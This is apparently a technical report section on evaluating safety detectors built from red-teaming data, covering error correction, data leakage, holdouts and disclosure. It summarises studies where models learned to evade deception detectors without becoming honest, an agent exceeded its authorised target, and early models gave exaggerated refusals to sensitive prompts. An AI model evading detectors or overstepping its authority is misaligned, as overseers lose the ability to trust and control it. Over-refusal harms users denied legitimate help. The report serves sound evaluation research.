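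Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each response was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages situations to provoke serious misbehaviour, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed almost perfectly. The researchers were unsure whether this means that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency towards misbehaviour or that Petri's overall scores depend heavily on common faults. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

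### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

All these failure rates measure how often the detector flags a response, so they include harmless responses flagged by mistake and leave out failures the detector missed. A developer who knows how often each mistake happens can apply a standard correction.

The correction uses recall and specificity, the share of harmless cases that the detector correctly leaves unflagged (one minus the false-positive rate). The flag rate is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

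flag rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as graders. The numerator subtracts the false-positive rate from the flag rate, and dividing by the denominator corrects for missed failures. If recall and specificity sum to 1, the detector flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, and the formula is undefined.

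Suppose a detector with 99% specificity flags 3% of Assistant A's responses and 2% of Assistant B's. B seems to fail a third less often than A. If the detector's recall on A is 95%, A's true failure rate is (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.95 − 0.01), or about 2.1%. B's true failure rate depends on the detector's recall on B.

| Recall on B | B's true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
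| 30% | 3.4% |

If recall on B is only 50%, the two models fail about equally often. A detector built from A's failures could well lose that much recall on a model that fails in other ways. A developer who corrects both flag rates using the 95% recall measured on A would report that failures had halved, a larger error than if they had left the rates uncorrected.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction and provides a confidence interval for it. The developer measures the grader's recall and specificity on a calibration set, a sample that people have labelled. Unlike some alternatives, the correction still works if failures are much more common in this sample than in the test data, so it suits red-teaming data, where failures are heavily over-represented.

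However, the method assumes that the grader's recall and specificity are the same on both sets of responses. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that developers commonly use the same grader and instructions for both. That can be reasonable when both sets are samples of one model's responses, but it is a much stronger assumption when the responses come from different models.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. He compared how accurately Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma was better by 4.8 percentage points. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and in particular accepted too many of Gemma's wrong answers. The table gives the estimated difference in percentage points, with positive numbers favouring Gemma and 95% intervals in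 brackets.

| Method | Grader: Mistral Large | Grader: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw grades ranked the wrong model higher. Correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake larger, and the resulting interval excluded the true value. Separate error rates gave intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ first estimates a model's accuracy from human labels on a sample of its answers, then adjusts the estimate using the grader's results on the rest. It ranked the right model higher but overstated the difference.

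These graders were unusually poor, so a good safety detector should cause smaller errors. But the problem persisted on mathematics questions, where the graders worked better. The two models were almost equally accurate on these questions, and the graders' measured quality did not differ clearly between the models, yet the shared correction still wrongly favoured Qwen by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other. Fiedler recommends reporting recall and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when they are low or differ between models.

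Estimating these error rates takes many labels. Suppose people have labelled 50 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses from each assistant, and the detector has run on another 10,000. The variance formula from Lee and colleagues, without their small-sample adjustments, gives estimates of roughly 2.1% ± 0.7 points for A and 2.0% ± 1.5 points for B. About 70% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, even with 1,000 harmless examples, because a one-point change in specificity is as large as half of B's flag rate.

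For rare behaviours, having people read the flagged responses and discard the false alarms is easier and quicker than finding the failures that the detector missed. If the detector had 50% recall on B, about one in 96 unflagged responses would be a missed failure, so someone would have to read around 4,800 unflagged responses to find 50 of them, and far more for a rarer behaviour.

False alarms can also make a later model look less safe than an earlier one. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on the Challenging Prompts, its failure rate for hate was 13.2%, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and attributed the result to requests to translate text containing disallowed content; its policies allow such translations. Applying GPT-5.4's false-positive rate to GPT-5.5 would not have corrected this, so someone had to look at the responses.

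### What old failures can still measure

A developer can still use a set of old failures to check whether those particular failures have gone away. If a later model fails on 40% of those cases, the developer has direct evidence of a problem, whatever the model's failure rate in ordinary use.

A rise in failures is also more informative than a fall. Selecting cases from A's failures tends to make B look better, so selection is unlikely to explain why B does worse than A on a rerun. If the developer has ruled out a grading error like the one with GPT-5.5, B has probably regressed on a known problem.

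OpenAI recently used the Hugging Face break-in this way, building a new test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra is less likely to repeat that failure in similar tasks, but weaker evidence of general safety, because two equally safe models in the A and B example differed by almost as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

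Sets of failures are also hard to replace for rare, severe harms. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Requests for help with a biological weapon may be rarer than that, yet a single useful answer could do serious harm. Testers can put hundreds of such requests to a new model. From the failure rate, the developer can learn whether the model will answer them, though not how often users will make them.

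## What happens when the model is trained on the same data?

Developers often use red-teaming data to train the later model to avoid the failures found in the earlier one, as well as to build detectors and test models. Ganguli and colleagues include this training in their definition of red teaming, which is probing a model for harmful outputs "and then updating the model to avoid such outputs".

A developer can train the model on the recorded prompts, train it on the detector's scores, or use those scores to choose between versions of it. All of these can make the model safer, but they can also lower the measured failure rate more than the true rate.

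### Training on the prompts

The most direct approach is to pair each prompt that caused a failure with a better response and train the model to prefer that response. Suppose an assistant fails in 40% of attacks from each of ten equally common attack families, and testers have recorded five of the families. After training, it fails in 2% of attacks from those five and 30% from the others. On a test made from the old records, the failure rate falls from 40% to 2%, but across all ten families it is 16%. Even a perfect detector would give this misleading result, because the test prompts come only from the recorded families.

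*Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) tested this kind of repair. Its method, GBRT, automatically searches for prompts that make a model respond unsafely. The researchers collected 224 of the most successful prompts from two versions of GBRT, trained the model to respond more safely to them, and ran both versions again. They had also attacked another safer model, trained on human raters' data. The table gives the share of prompts that drew an unsafe response, according to a separate classifier.

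| Source of attacks | Original model | Trained on raters' data | Trained on the 224 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBRT | 33% | 18% | 2% |
| GBRT, response-only version | 42% | 0% | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11% | 1% | Not reported |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 3% | 1% | Not reported |

Training on the 224 prompts clearly helped, and not just on those prompts, because the searches were free to find new ones. The resulting model did much better than the other safer model against standard GBRT, but worse against the response-only version. Its training prompts came from these same two searches, so the results don't show how well it would resist a different kind of attack.

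Research on the board game Go gives a reason for caution. *All Publications*, a list of research summaries from the safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a 2024 study of three ways to defend Go-playing programs. The defences worked against known attacks, but the researchers then found new kinds that undermined them.

### Training on the detector's scores

A developer can also run the detector on the model's responses during training and reward the model for those that score well. If the developer then uses the same detector for the final test, any mistakes the detector makes affect both the training and the test result, even if the prompts are all new.

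Suppose a detector catches 90% of plain false claims, such as "I checked every hour", and 10% of hedged ones, such as "it should have come back by now, from what I saw". The table shows two possible results of training, ignoring false positives.

| | Plain false claims | Hedged false claims | True failure rate | Flag rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 1% | 10% | 8.2% | 82% |
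| After training, hedged claims unchanged | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1.0% | 50% |
| After training, hedged claims more common | 1% | 3% | 4% | 1.2% | 30% |

In the second row, training has removed most of the failures that the detector could recognise, and the model has not replaced one kind of false claim with another. A larger share of the remaining failures are hard to detect, so the flag rate falls by 88% while the true failure rate falls by 80%. In the third row, the flag rate falls by 85% and the true failure rate by only 60%. A developer who corrected this flag rate using the 82% recall measured before training would estimate that the model fails 1.5% of the time, when it actually fails 4%.

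With enough training, the true result can get worse while the score keeps improving. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this overoptimisation and summarises an earlier experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a fixed "gold" scoring model in place of human judges. The researchers optimised a language model against a different scoring model. As the language model moved further from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell. The experiment was synthetic, so developers can't use it to predict when a particular safety detector will stop being useful.

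### Choosing between versions

A developer who never trains on the detector's scores may still use them to decide which version of a model to release. The best score will be partly luck, as it is when choosing repeatedly between detectors on one test set. A larger test reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if the detector recognises one version's failures better than another's.

Suppose one version fails 3% of the time and the detector catches 90% of its failures, so the flag rate is 2.7%. Another version fails 4% of the time, but the detector catches only half of its failures, so the flag rate is 2.0%. A developer comparing flag rates will choose the second version, which is less safe, and more test cases would only make them more confident in the choice.

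Choosing between versions probably distorts the result less than training does. Choosing one of 16 versions passes on at most four bits of information from the test, by the counting method Dwork and colleagues used, whereas training can use the scores of hundreds of thousands of responses. Choosing also can't leave the developer with a version worse than the worst of the 16.

### Anthropic's harmlessness scores

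In 2022 Anthropic used scores from the same preference model to train models, select responses and measure the results. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes training preference models on crowdworkers' choices between pairs of responses. The core dataset had 42,000 comparisons from red teaming, in which workers picked the more harmful response, and 44,000 in which they picked the more helpful one.

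Anthropic used the preference model's scores to build the rejection-sampling and reinforcement-learning models in its 2022 collection of attacks. Ganguli and colleagues later used the same preference model to measure how harmful the models' responses to attacks were. They acknowledge in a footnote that training had pushed the reinforcement-learning models towards harmlessness, so these models' scores would reflect this by design. They wrote "low harmlessness scores" in the footnote, apparently by mistake, since low scores mean more harmful responses.

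Ganguli and colleagues also had the attackers' own ratings, which the workers gave without knowing which model they had attacked. The models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger according to the preference model's scores, but the attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The abstract reports the increase in difficulty with size as a main finding, although it comes from the measure that these models had been trained to improve.

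The trend may still be real. Raters often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, which could hide a modest improvement. Anthropic also matched the size of each preference model to the size of the model it trained, so the larger models probably had a better training signal. But the same trend could appear if larger models were just better at producing responses that the preference model scored highly.

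Rejection sampling, which chooses responses by score, produced an improvement on both measures. Attackers found these models particularly hard to attack, which the researchers thought might be because the models tended to give evasive answers.

Human comparisons also support the claim that Anthropic's training made its models safer. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers judged models trained to be both helpful and harmless to be much less harmful than models trained only to be helpful. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), describes the difference as significant. These judgments did not depend on the preference model, but crowdworkers had also supplied that model's training data. Their choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the workers consistently overlooked some kind of harm, it could go unnoticed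 in both the training data and the human comparisons.

### Splitting the data to measure overfitting

Bai and colleagues also measured how much training on a preference model's scores can inflate those scores. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained language models to score well with one preference model and, as training progressed, also scored them with the other.

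The two scores agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the preference model used for training gave the higher score. A developer who looked only at that score would have overestimated the later progress. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. The gap may understate the problem, because both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers and the researchers warn that the two preference models could share weaknesses.

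A comparison with people's preferences found a similar gap, though only for helpfulness. The preference model's scores significantly overestimated how strongly crowdworkers would prefer later versions of a model to the starting version. The scores were for single responses that each version wrote at the end of existing conversations, while crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. When Bai and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' conversations instead, a significant part of the gap disappeared. So a score that is too high doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned to exploit the scoring model's mistakes.

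Training on harmlessness scores also led many early models to give the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Workers had always chosen the more harmful response, so the data showed what to avoid but included few good answers to harmful requests, and a refusal was enough to score well. A detector of harmful responses would have passed these exaggerated responses, so the models' failure rate would not have shown the problem. The researchers had to train on a larger share of helpfulness prompts to reduce it.

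### A separate judge for gradient-based red teaming

Wichers and colleagues expected their search method, GBRT, to exploit the mistakes of its safety classifier. GBRT calculates how small changes to a prompt would affect the classifier's score for the response, then changes the prompt to make the response score as less safe. The classifier and the model under attack each had 2 billion parameters.

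The researchers judged the results with a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier trained on crowdworkers' safety ratings, because the search might overfit to the first classifier and find responses that it labels unsafe but that seem safe. The table shows how often each classifier labelled a response unsafe.

| Version of GBRT | Classifier used in the search | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
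| Standard | 71% | 33% |
| With a reward for realistic prompts | 94% | 86% |
| Response-only | 24% | 42% |

For standard GBRT, more than half of the apparent successes disappeared. Some of the responses were only stray characters. In other cases, the first classifier flagged a harmless response because the prompt was offensive. The response-only version prevents this by giving the classifier only the response during the search. Its 24% is not a fair measure of overfitting, because the classifier also received the prompt when it produced that figure.

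The separate classifier made the results more credible, but it came from the same model family as the first and may have shared some of its weaknesses. The classifiers were known to be weak in German because they had learned mostly from English, and several searches produced many German prompts. For one version, translating the responses into English before judging them cut the success rate from 24% to 19%. Two of the researchers rated the prompts for coherence and toxicity, but they did not report human ratings of whether the responses were unsafe.

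The search changed the prompts to make responses look unsafe, so the first classifier's mistakes exaggerated the number of failures. When a developer trains a model to make its responses look safe, mistakes tend to hide failures instead. A separate judge is useful in both cases, but in the second it has to check the responses the first detector passed as well as those it flagged.

### When a deception detector stays useful

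FAR.AI's *The Obfuscation Atlas* (February 2026) trained models on coding tasks and penalised them when detectors found signs of deception in their activations. According to the summary in *All Publications*, some models learned to avoid detection without becoming honest. The detectors remained useful when training also included a sufficiently strong penalty for moving away from the original model. FAR.AI concludes that deception detectors can be viable training signals against reward hacking.

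An earlier FAR.AI study, from June 2025, found that training with lie detectors reduced deception under similar conditions. The detector had to catch a high share of lies, and the penalty for moving away from the original model had to be strong. Training also had to be off-policy, meaning the model learned from responses collected beforehand instead of ones it wrote during training.

The penalty for change works by subtracting an amount from the model's reward:

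total reward = score − λ × distance from the original model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's responses have changed. The developer sets the penalty's strength with λ. A strong penalty probably helps partly by keeping the model similar to the one the detector was built for. In the DolusChat experiments, an old probe worked about as well as a retrained one on models that had stayed close to their starting point.

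Ordinary training may not include a strong enough penalty. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001, and the distance was typically below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. By their formula, people would prefer a response that scores 0.1 points higher than another only about 52% of the time. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary for their purposes.

A strong penalty also limits how much the model can improve, and it doesn't protect against every kind of detector error. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 study also summarised in *All Publications*, found that KL penalties work well when extreme scoring errors are very rare but can fail when such errors are more common. A developer would still need a separate test to know whether the model had become more honest.

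### Repairing the model and replacing the test

If red teamers find that an assistant gives dangerous medical advice and the developer leaves the fault alone to keep next year's test results comparable, users will keep receiving that advice. That would be hard to justify, especially when training can reduce the problem. Another 2024 study in *All Publications* found that training on attacks significantly improved language models' robustness, but making the models larger did not by itself.

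A test made from an earlier model's failures favours its successor even if the successor isn't trained on them. A developer who left a known fault unrepaired to preserve the test would be exposing users to that fault for the sake of a biased comparison.

It makes more sense to repair the model and replace the test. The developer can keep the old prompts to check that the repair still works, but needs new attacks on the repaired model to find out whether it is safer in general. If the detector's scores helped to train or select the model, the developer also needs people or a separately built detector to judge the new responses.

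Bai and colleagues found that new data can improve training too. For about five weeks, they gave crowdworkers updated models roughly once a week and used the new comparisons to retrain the preference models and the language models. In a controlled experiment, they trained one language model only on comparisons from the original models, and another on the same number of comparisons from a mix of original and newer models. Crowdworkers preferred the second model. Both models were trained only for helpfulness, so the experiment doesn't show how much fresh red-teaming data would improve safety.

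## How can red-teaming data be divided between building and testing?

Suppose a team has 1,000 records of Assistant A falsely claiming to have worked in the background. The records come from eight testers, several versions of the assistant and 20 attack families. The team needs some of them to build a detector and others to test it, and will later run the detector on Assistant B. The team makes most of the decisions that determine whether the test is trustworthy before it writes a grading prompt or trains a classifier.

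### Dividing the records

For each record, the team first notes the tester, the date, the model version, the attack family and, if the prompt was reworded or translated, the original prompt. The best time to do this is during the red-teaming, because months later the team may not remember which prompts were variations of which.

Someone then has to decide what counts as one family. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry body that publishes AI tests, assigns each single-message jailbreak to one of 17 mechanisms, according to which is dominant. A small team can use the same rule with different categories. If a record could belong to two families, its near-copies might end up on both sides of the split.

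Records can also share a question. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers on the responses of 16 models to the same questions. They kept all the responses to a question on the same side of the split, because with a random split the classifier could have learned from one model's response that a question tends to produce unsafe responses, then recognised the question in the test. But the same four attack techniques appear in both the training and test data, so the results don't show how the classifiers would handle a new technique.

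Sources that look separate may need merging too. *When Benchmarks Lie* left out one dataset at a time, but first combined two that used identical system prompts about protecting a password.

Splitting by family, tester and model version at once uses up data quickly. If the team holds out a fifth of each, and the three are unrelated, only 51% of the records (0.8³) contain nothing held out and can go into training. Another 0.8% (0.2³), or eight of the 1,000, are new in all three respects, and the other 480 or so are new in one or two.

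Those mixed records are still useful as separate tests. *The Model's Tell* (2026), a study of attacks that extract confidential text from a model's context, has one test set with familiar attacks on new content, one with new attacks on familiar content, and one in which both are new. If a detector does well on the first and badly on the second, its developers know that it has trouble with new attack methods.

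With only 1,000 records, the team should give priority to holding out whole families of attacks, since an unfamiliar attack is probably the greatest threat to the detector. It can also hold out failures from the newest version of Assistant A to approximate the move to Assistant B, but it should check the list of models to confirm that this version is absent from the training data. Jeon and colleagues say that their test includes models released after they assembled the training data, but two of the four test models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also among the 16 that supplied training responses.

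### Sealing the holdout and freezing the detector

Before design begins, someone who is not building the detector should choose the held-out families at random and store them where the builders can't read them. Otherwise, the builders will write instructions that cover the failures they have read. The same person can arrange the labelling. If the definition of a false claim changes later, labellers can update the held-out records without telling the builders what is in them.

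Repeatedly checking results on the same holdout inflates the score, so the team logs each check with the date, the detector version and what the builders saw, whether that was an overall score, scores for each family or the text of the missed cases. Once the builders have read the missed cases, the team should retire that holdout and use its records for training or regression tests.

Before looking at the held-out data, the team freezes the detector, including its instructions, its threshold and the exact version of any language model it uses. The team also writes down which results it will report, much as Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

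The team should set the detector's threshold on ordinary traffic. *Beyond AUROC* set thresholds so that detectors would flag 5% of 200 curated, harmless instructions. One detector then flagged between about 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on which model it was monitoring. The team therefore needs one sample of real traffic to set the threshold and another to measure the false-positive rate.

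After the sealed test, people should attack the frozen detector with new methods, as red teamers did with each generation of Constitutional Classifiers. The team also runs the detector on newly labelled responses from Assistant B and reports those results separately from Assistant A's.

People should also read a random sample of the traffic that the detector did not flag. If they read 3,000 exchanges and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged exchanges is a failure. In a million unflagged exchanges, that still allows nearly 1,000 missed failures, so a detector that correctly flagged 95 could have recall as low as 9%. The sample is still worth reading because it would almost certainly include a new kind of failure that occurred once in 500 exchanges.

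### How many failures are enough

If a detector's true recall is *r*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent failures is *r*ⁿ. A detector with 95% recall would catch all of 60 failures only 4.6% of the time. A team that sees no misses in 60 fresh failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that recall is at least about 95%.

If the detector misses one failure in 60, the test supports a recall of only about 92%. Getting back to 95% would take 93 failures with only one miss, and supporting 99% would take about 300 with no misses.

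These numbers assume that each failure is an independent test, which is rarely true of red-teaming records. If a detector recognises one false claim about an atlas, it will probably recognise the other 49 that a tester made by changing the title. The usual correction is the design effect, which Kaur applies to red-teaming prompts:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

effective sample size = number of records ÷ design effect.

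Here *m* is the number of records in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. The correlation is 0 if the result for one record reveals nothing about the others in its family, and 1 if the detector always catches either the whole family or none of it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a related correction for test questions that come in groups, and notes that with perfect correlation each group counts as a single observation.

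For the team's 1,000 records in 20 equal families, with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the records carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. The table gives the results for other numbers of families and records.

| Attack families | Records in each | Total records | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 27 |
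| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 |

Forty well-chosen records provide more than two-thirds as much information as the full 1,000. At this correlation, 20 families can't provide more information than 40 independent failures, however many records they contain. A team with money for more testing should therefore look for new families before collecting more examples of the old ones.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies the usual margin of error by the square root of the design effect. If the detector caught 90% of the 1,000 records, the usual formula would give a margin of about 1.9 percentage points either way. The corrected margin would be about 9.4 points.

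The same paper suggests using the average family size when families are unequal. This can be very misleading for red-teaming data, where a few prolific testers may write most of the attacks. Suppose one family has 905 records and the other 19 have five each. The average is still 50, but more than 90% of the records belong to one family. The exact calculation, which weights each family by its size, gives an effective sample of fewer than three. Limiting how many records each family contributes to the test avoids this problem.

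The correlation is also hard to estimate. If the detector catches everything, the results don't vary, so the team can't calculate the correlation from them and has to use a figure from earlier tests or try several values. Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into the standard formulas gives only a rough approximation.

Even so, the approximation shows that a small holdout provides only weak evidence of recall. If the team holds out five of its 20 families, the 250 records in them provide about as much evidence as ten independent failures. A perfect score would support only a claim that recall is at least about 74%.

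### Checking for leakage

After splitting the records, the team should check whether anything in the test set also appears in the training data. The simplest way is to search for identical text, as *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* did for its random split, but this misses near-copies.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, used a looser check on the training data for Tri-Guard, a detector that reviews an agent's planned actions. They looked for runs of consecutive words (n-grams) that also appeared in their two test benchmarks. Short runs overlapped because they are mostly common phrases, but for runs of 10 and 13 words the overlap was 0% in all six groups of test text.

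An n-gram check would catch many copies with only small changes. "You promised last night to watch the library's catalogue for me. Is the atlas back?" has 13 words before the book's title, so versions that change only the title would match. But the check would miss "Yesterday evening you agreed to keep an eye on their listings. Has the book of maps been returned?", which is the same attack in different words.

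That weakness matters here because Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.4 merge and rewrite tasks from existing collections to make the training data. Rewriting breaks up long runs of words, so the overlap could be zero even if some of the original tasks closely resembled the test tasks. Their result is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but it can't establish their conclusion that Tri-Guard's results reflect generalisation rather than memorisation.

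Comparing embeddings can catch paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and similar texts should get similar lists. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to check the training data of a detector that judges an agent's actions before they happen. For each test example, they found the most similar training example and measured the similarity on a scale where 1 means the embeddings match.

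When only the user's instructions were compared, at most 0.3% of the examples in each of five benchmarks had a similarity of 0.90 or more to any training example. Descriptions of the agent's tools overlapped more, with close matches for 29% of the examples in one benchmark.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the overlap mattered. They removed the 186 of 3,000 training examples that contained a tool very similar to one in a benchmark, and trained a second version of the detector on the rest. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 79.2% with the full data and 80.9% with the filtered data. Accuracy rose on three benchmarks and fell on the fourth, from 73.8% to 71.4%.

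Filtered retraining is a better test than a similarity score, because it measures whether the suspicious examples helped. The results make it unlikely that familiar tools explain StepGuard's performance. However, each version was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Both versions also lacked the final stage of StepGuard's training, which used another 4,000 unfiltered examples.

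More importantly, neither team's comparison covered the wording of the malicious instructions that many attacks in these papers hide in something the agent reads, such as a tool's output. Zheng and colleagues compared users' instructions and tool descriptions, and Sun and colleagues compared tasks and tools. Repeated wording in the hidden instructions could let a detector recognise an attack by its phrasing. StepGuard's training examples also follow the list of risk types from ATBench, one of its test benchmarks. Comparing texts cannot measure the advantage of knowing in advance which kinds of risk a test contains.

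A small team can check its leakage test by adding reworded copies of test records to the training data and counting how many the leakage test finds. The team must then remove the copies. For attack methods that look different on the surface, people have to read the closest matches from each family and decide whether they are the same attack.

Fresh data avoids much of this difficulty. After training StepGuard, Zheng and colleagues chose 100 records of agents' work from a separate NVIDIA dataset, and people labelled each by what the agent had done. Nobody had used these records to tune the detector. StepGuard caught 44 of the 50 unsafe records and wrongly flagged 12 of the 50 safe ones. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from roughly 76% to 94%.

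### When failures are too scarce to hold back

For severe failures, a sealed holdout can weaken the detector while providing little evidence of how well it works. A team may have hundreds of false claims about a catalogue but only 12 confirmed cases of an agent doing something dangerous. Holding back six of the 12 halves the examples available for building the detector. Even if the detector caught all six and the cases were independent, the team could conclude with 95% confidence only that recall is at least 61%.

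Holding back whole types of attack from training may reduce a detector's accuracy only slightly when other data is plentiful. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of StepGuard on two sources of risk and another on all eight, using the same number of examples. On the six sources left out of the first version's training, that version's accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 76.8% for the second and 49.6% for the model before training. But a team with 12 failures can't replace the ones it holds back, so its detector would probably lose more accuracy.

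Cross-validation by attack family makes fuller use of scarce data. The team leaves out one family, builds the detector from the others, tests it on the missing family, and repeats this for every family. It can then build the final detector from all the families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested AdvGuard, a detector of attempts to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, this way. AdvGuard's recall was at least 99.9% on each of four families left out in turn, with no false positives.

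Each test contained about 1,000 attacks, but the tests covered only four attack families. If those four were a random sample of all such families, success on every one would support only the claim that AdvGuard can handle at least 47% of families. The overall result is encouraging, but it is much stronger evidence about these four families than about a new one.

Cross-validation also works only if the team repeats every design decision without the held-out family. A team can retrain a classifier this way, but people who have read all 12 failures can't forget the two held-out ones when they rewrite a detector's instructions. Cross-validation by family will therefore usually give scores that are too high for prompted language models.

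Outside evaluators can solve that problem by keeping a test set that the builders never see. MLCommons does not disclose the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark, partly to reduce overfitting. But it selects them from published work, so developers may have trained on the same methods without knowing which are in the test. An outside set may also lack examples of specific behaviours, such as false claims of background work. The evaluator still has to limit and log the results it sends back.

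New red teaming is the best test of a frozen detector, because the attacks did not exist when the team designed it. It is also the most expensive, and the results depend on the attackers' methods. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that 3% of attacks from one automated search got past a particular safeguard, compared with 19% of attacks written by a language model. The language model had far fewer tries and did much worse than the search against the other safeguards. A team that had used only the search would have thought this safeguard stopped nearly all attacks.

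For common failures, the team should have enough cases to set aside several families, unseen, for the final test, and it should do so. For severe failures, the team would do better to build with all the old cases, use cross-validation as a rough guide, and spend the testing budget on new attacks produced by at least two different methods. If the detector will decide whether a model is safe enough to release, somebody outside the team should run the final test.

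### What a system card should disclose

An accurate published result can still leave out what a reader needs to interpret it. As Kaur notes, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. On one of those prompts, it failed in only about half of its responses. The card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive one.

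A developer can disclose the following about a detector without publishing any attacks:

- which models and testing campaigns supplied the failures, with dates, and how many attack families they represent
- how the developer defined the behaviour, who labelled the records and how often they agreed
- how the developer split the data, which leakage checks it ran and which parts of the records they covered
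- how many times anyone looked at the test results before the final version, and what changed afterwards
- whether the same data or the detector's scores helped to train or select the model under test
- recall for each attack family and each model, and the false-positive rate on real traffic, with the threshold, the number of cases and confidence intervals that allow for related records
- results from new attacks on the frozen detector, and from people's reading of unflagged traffic
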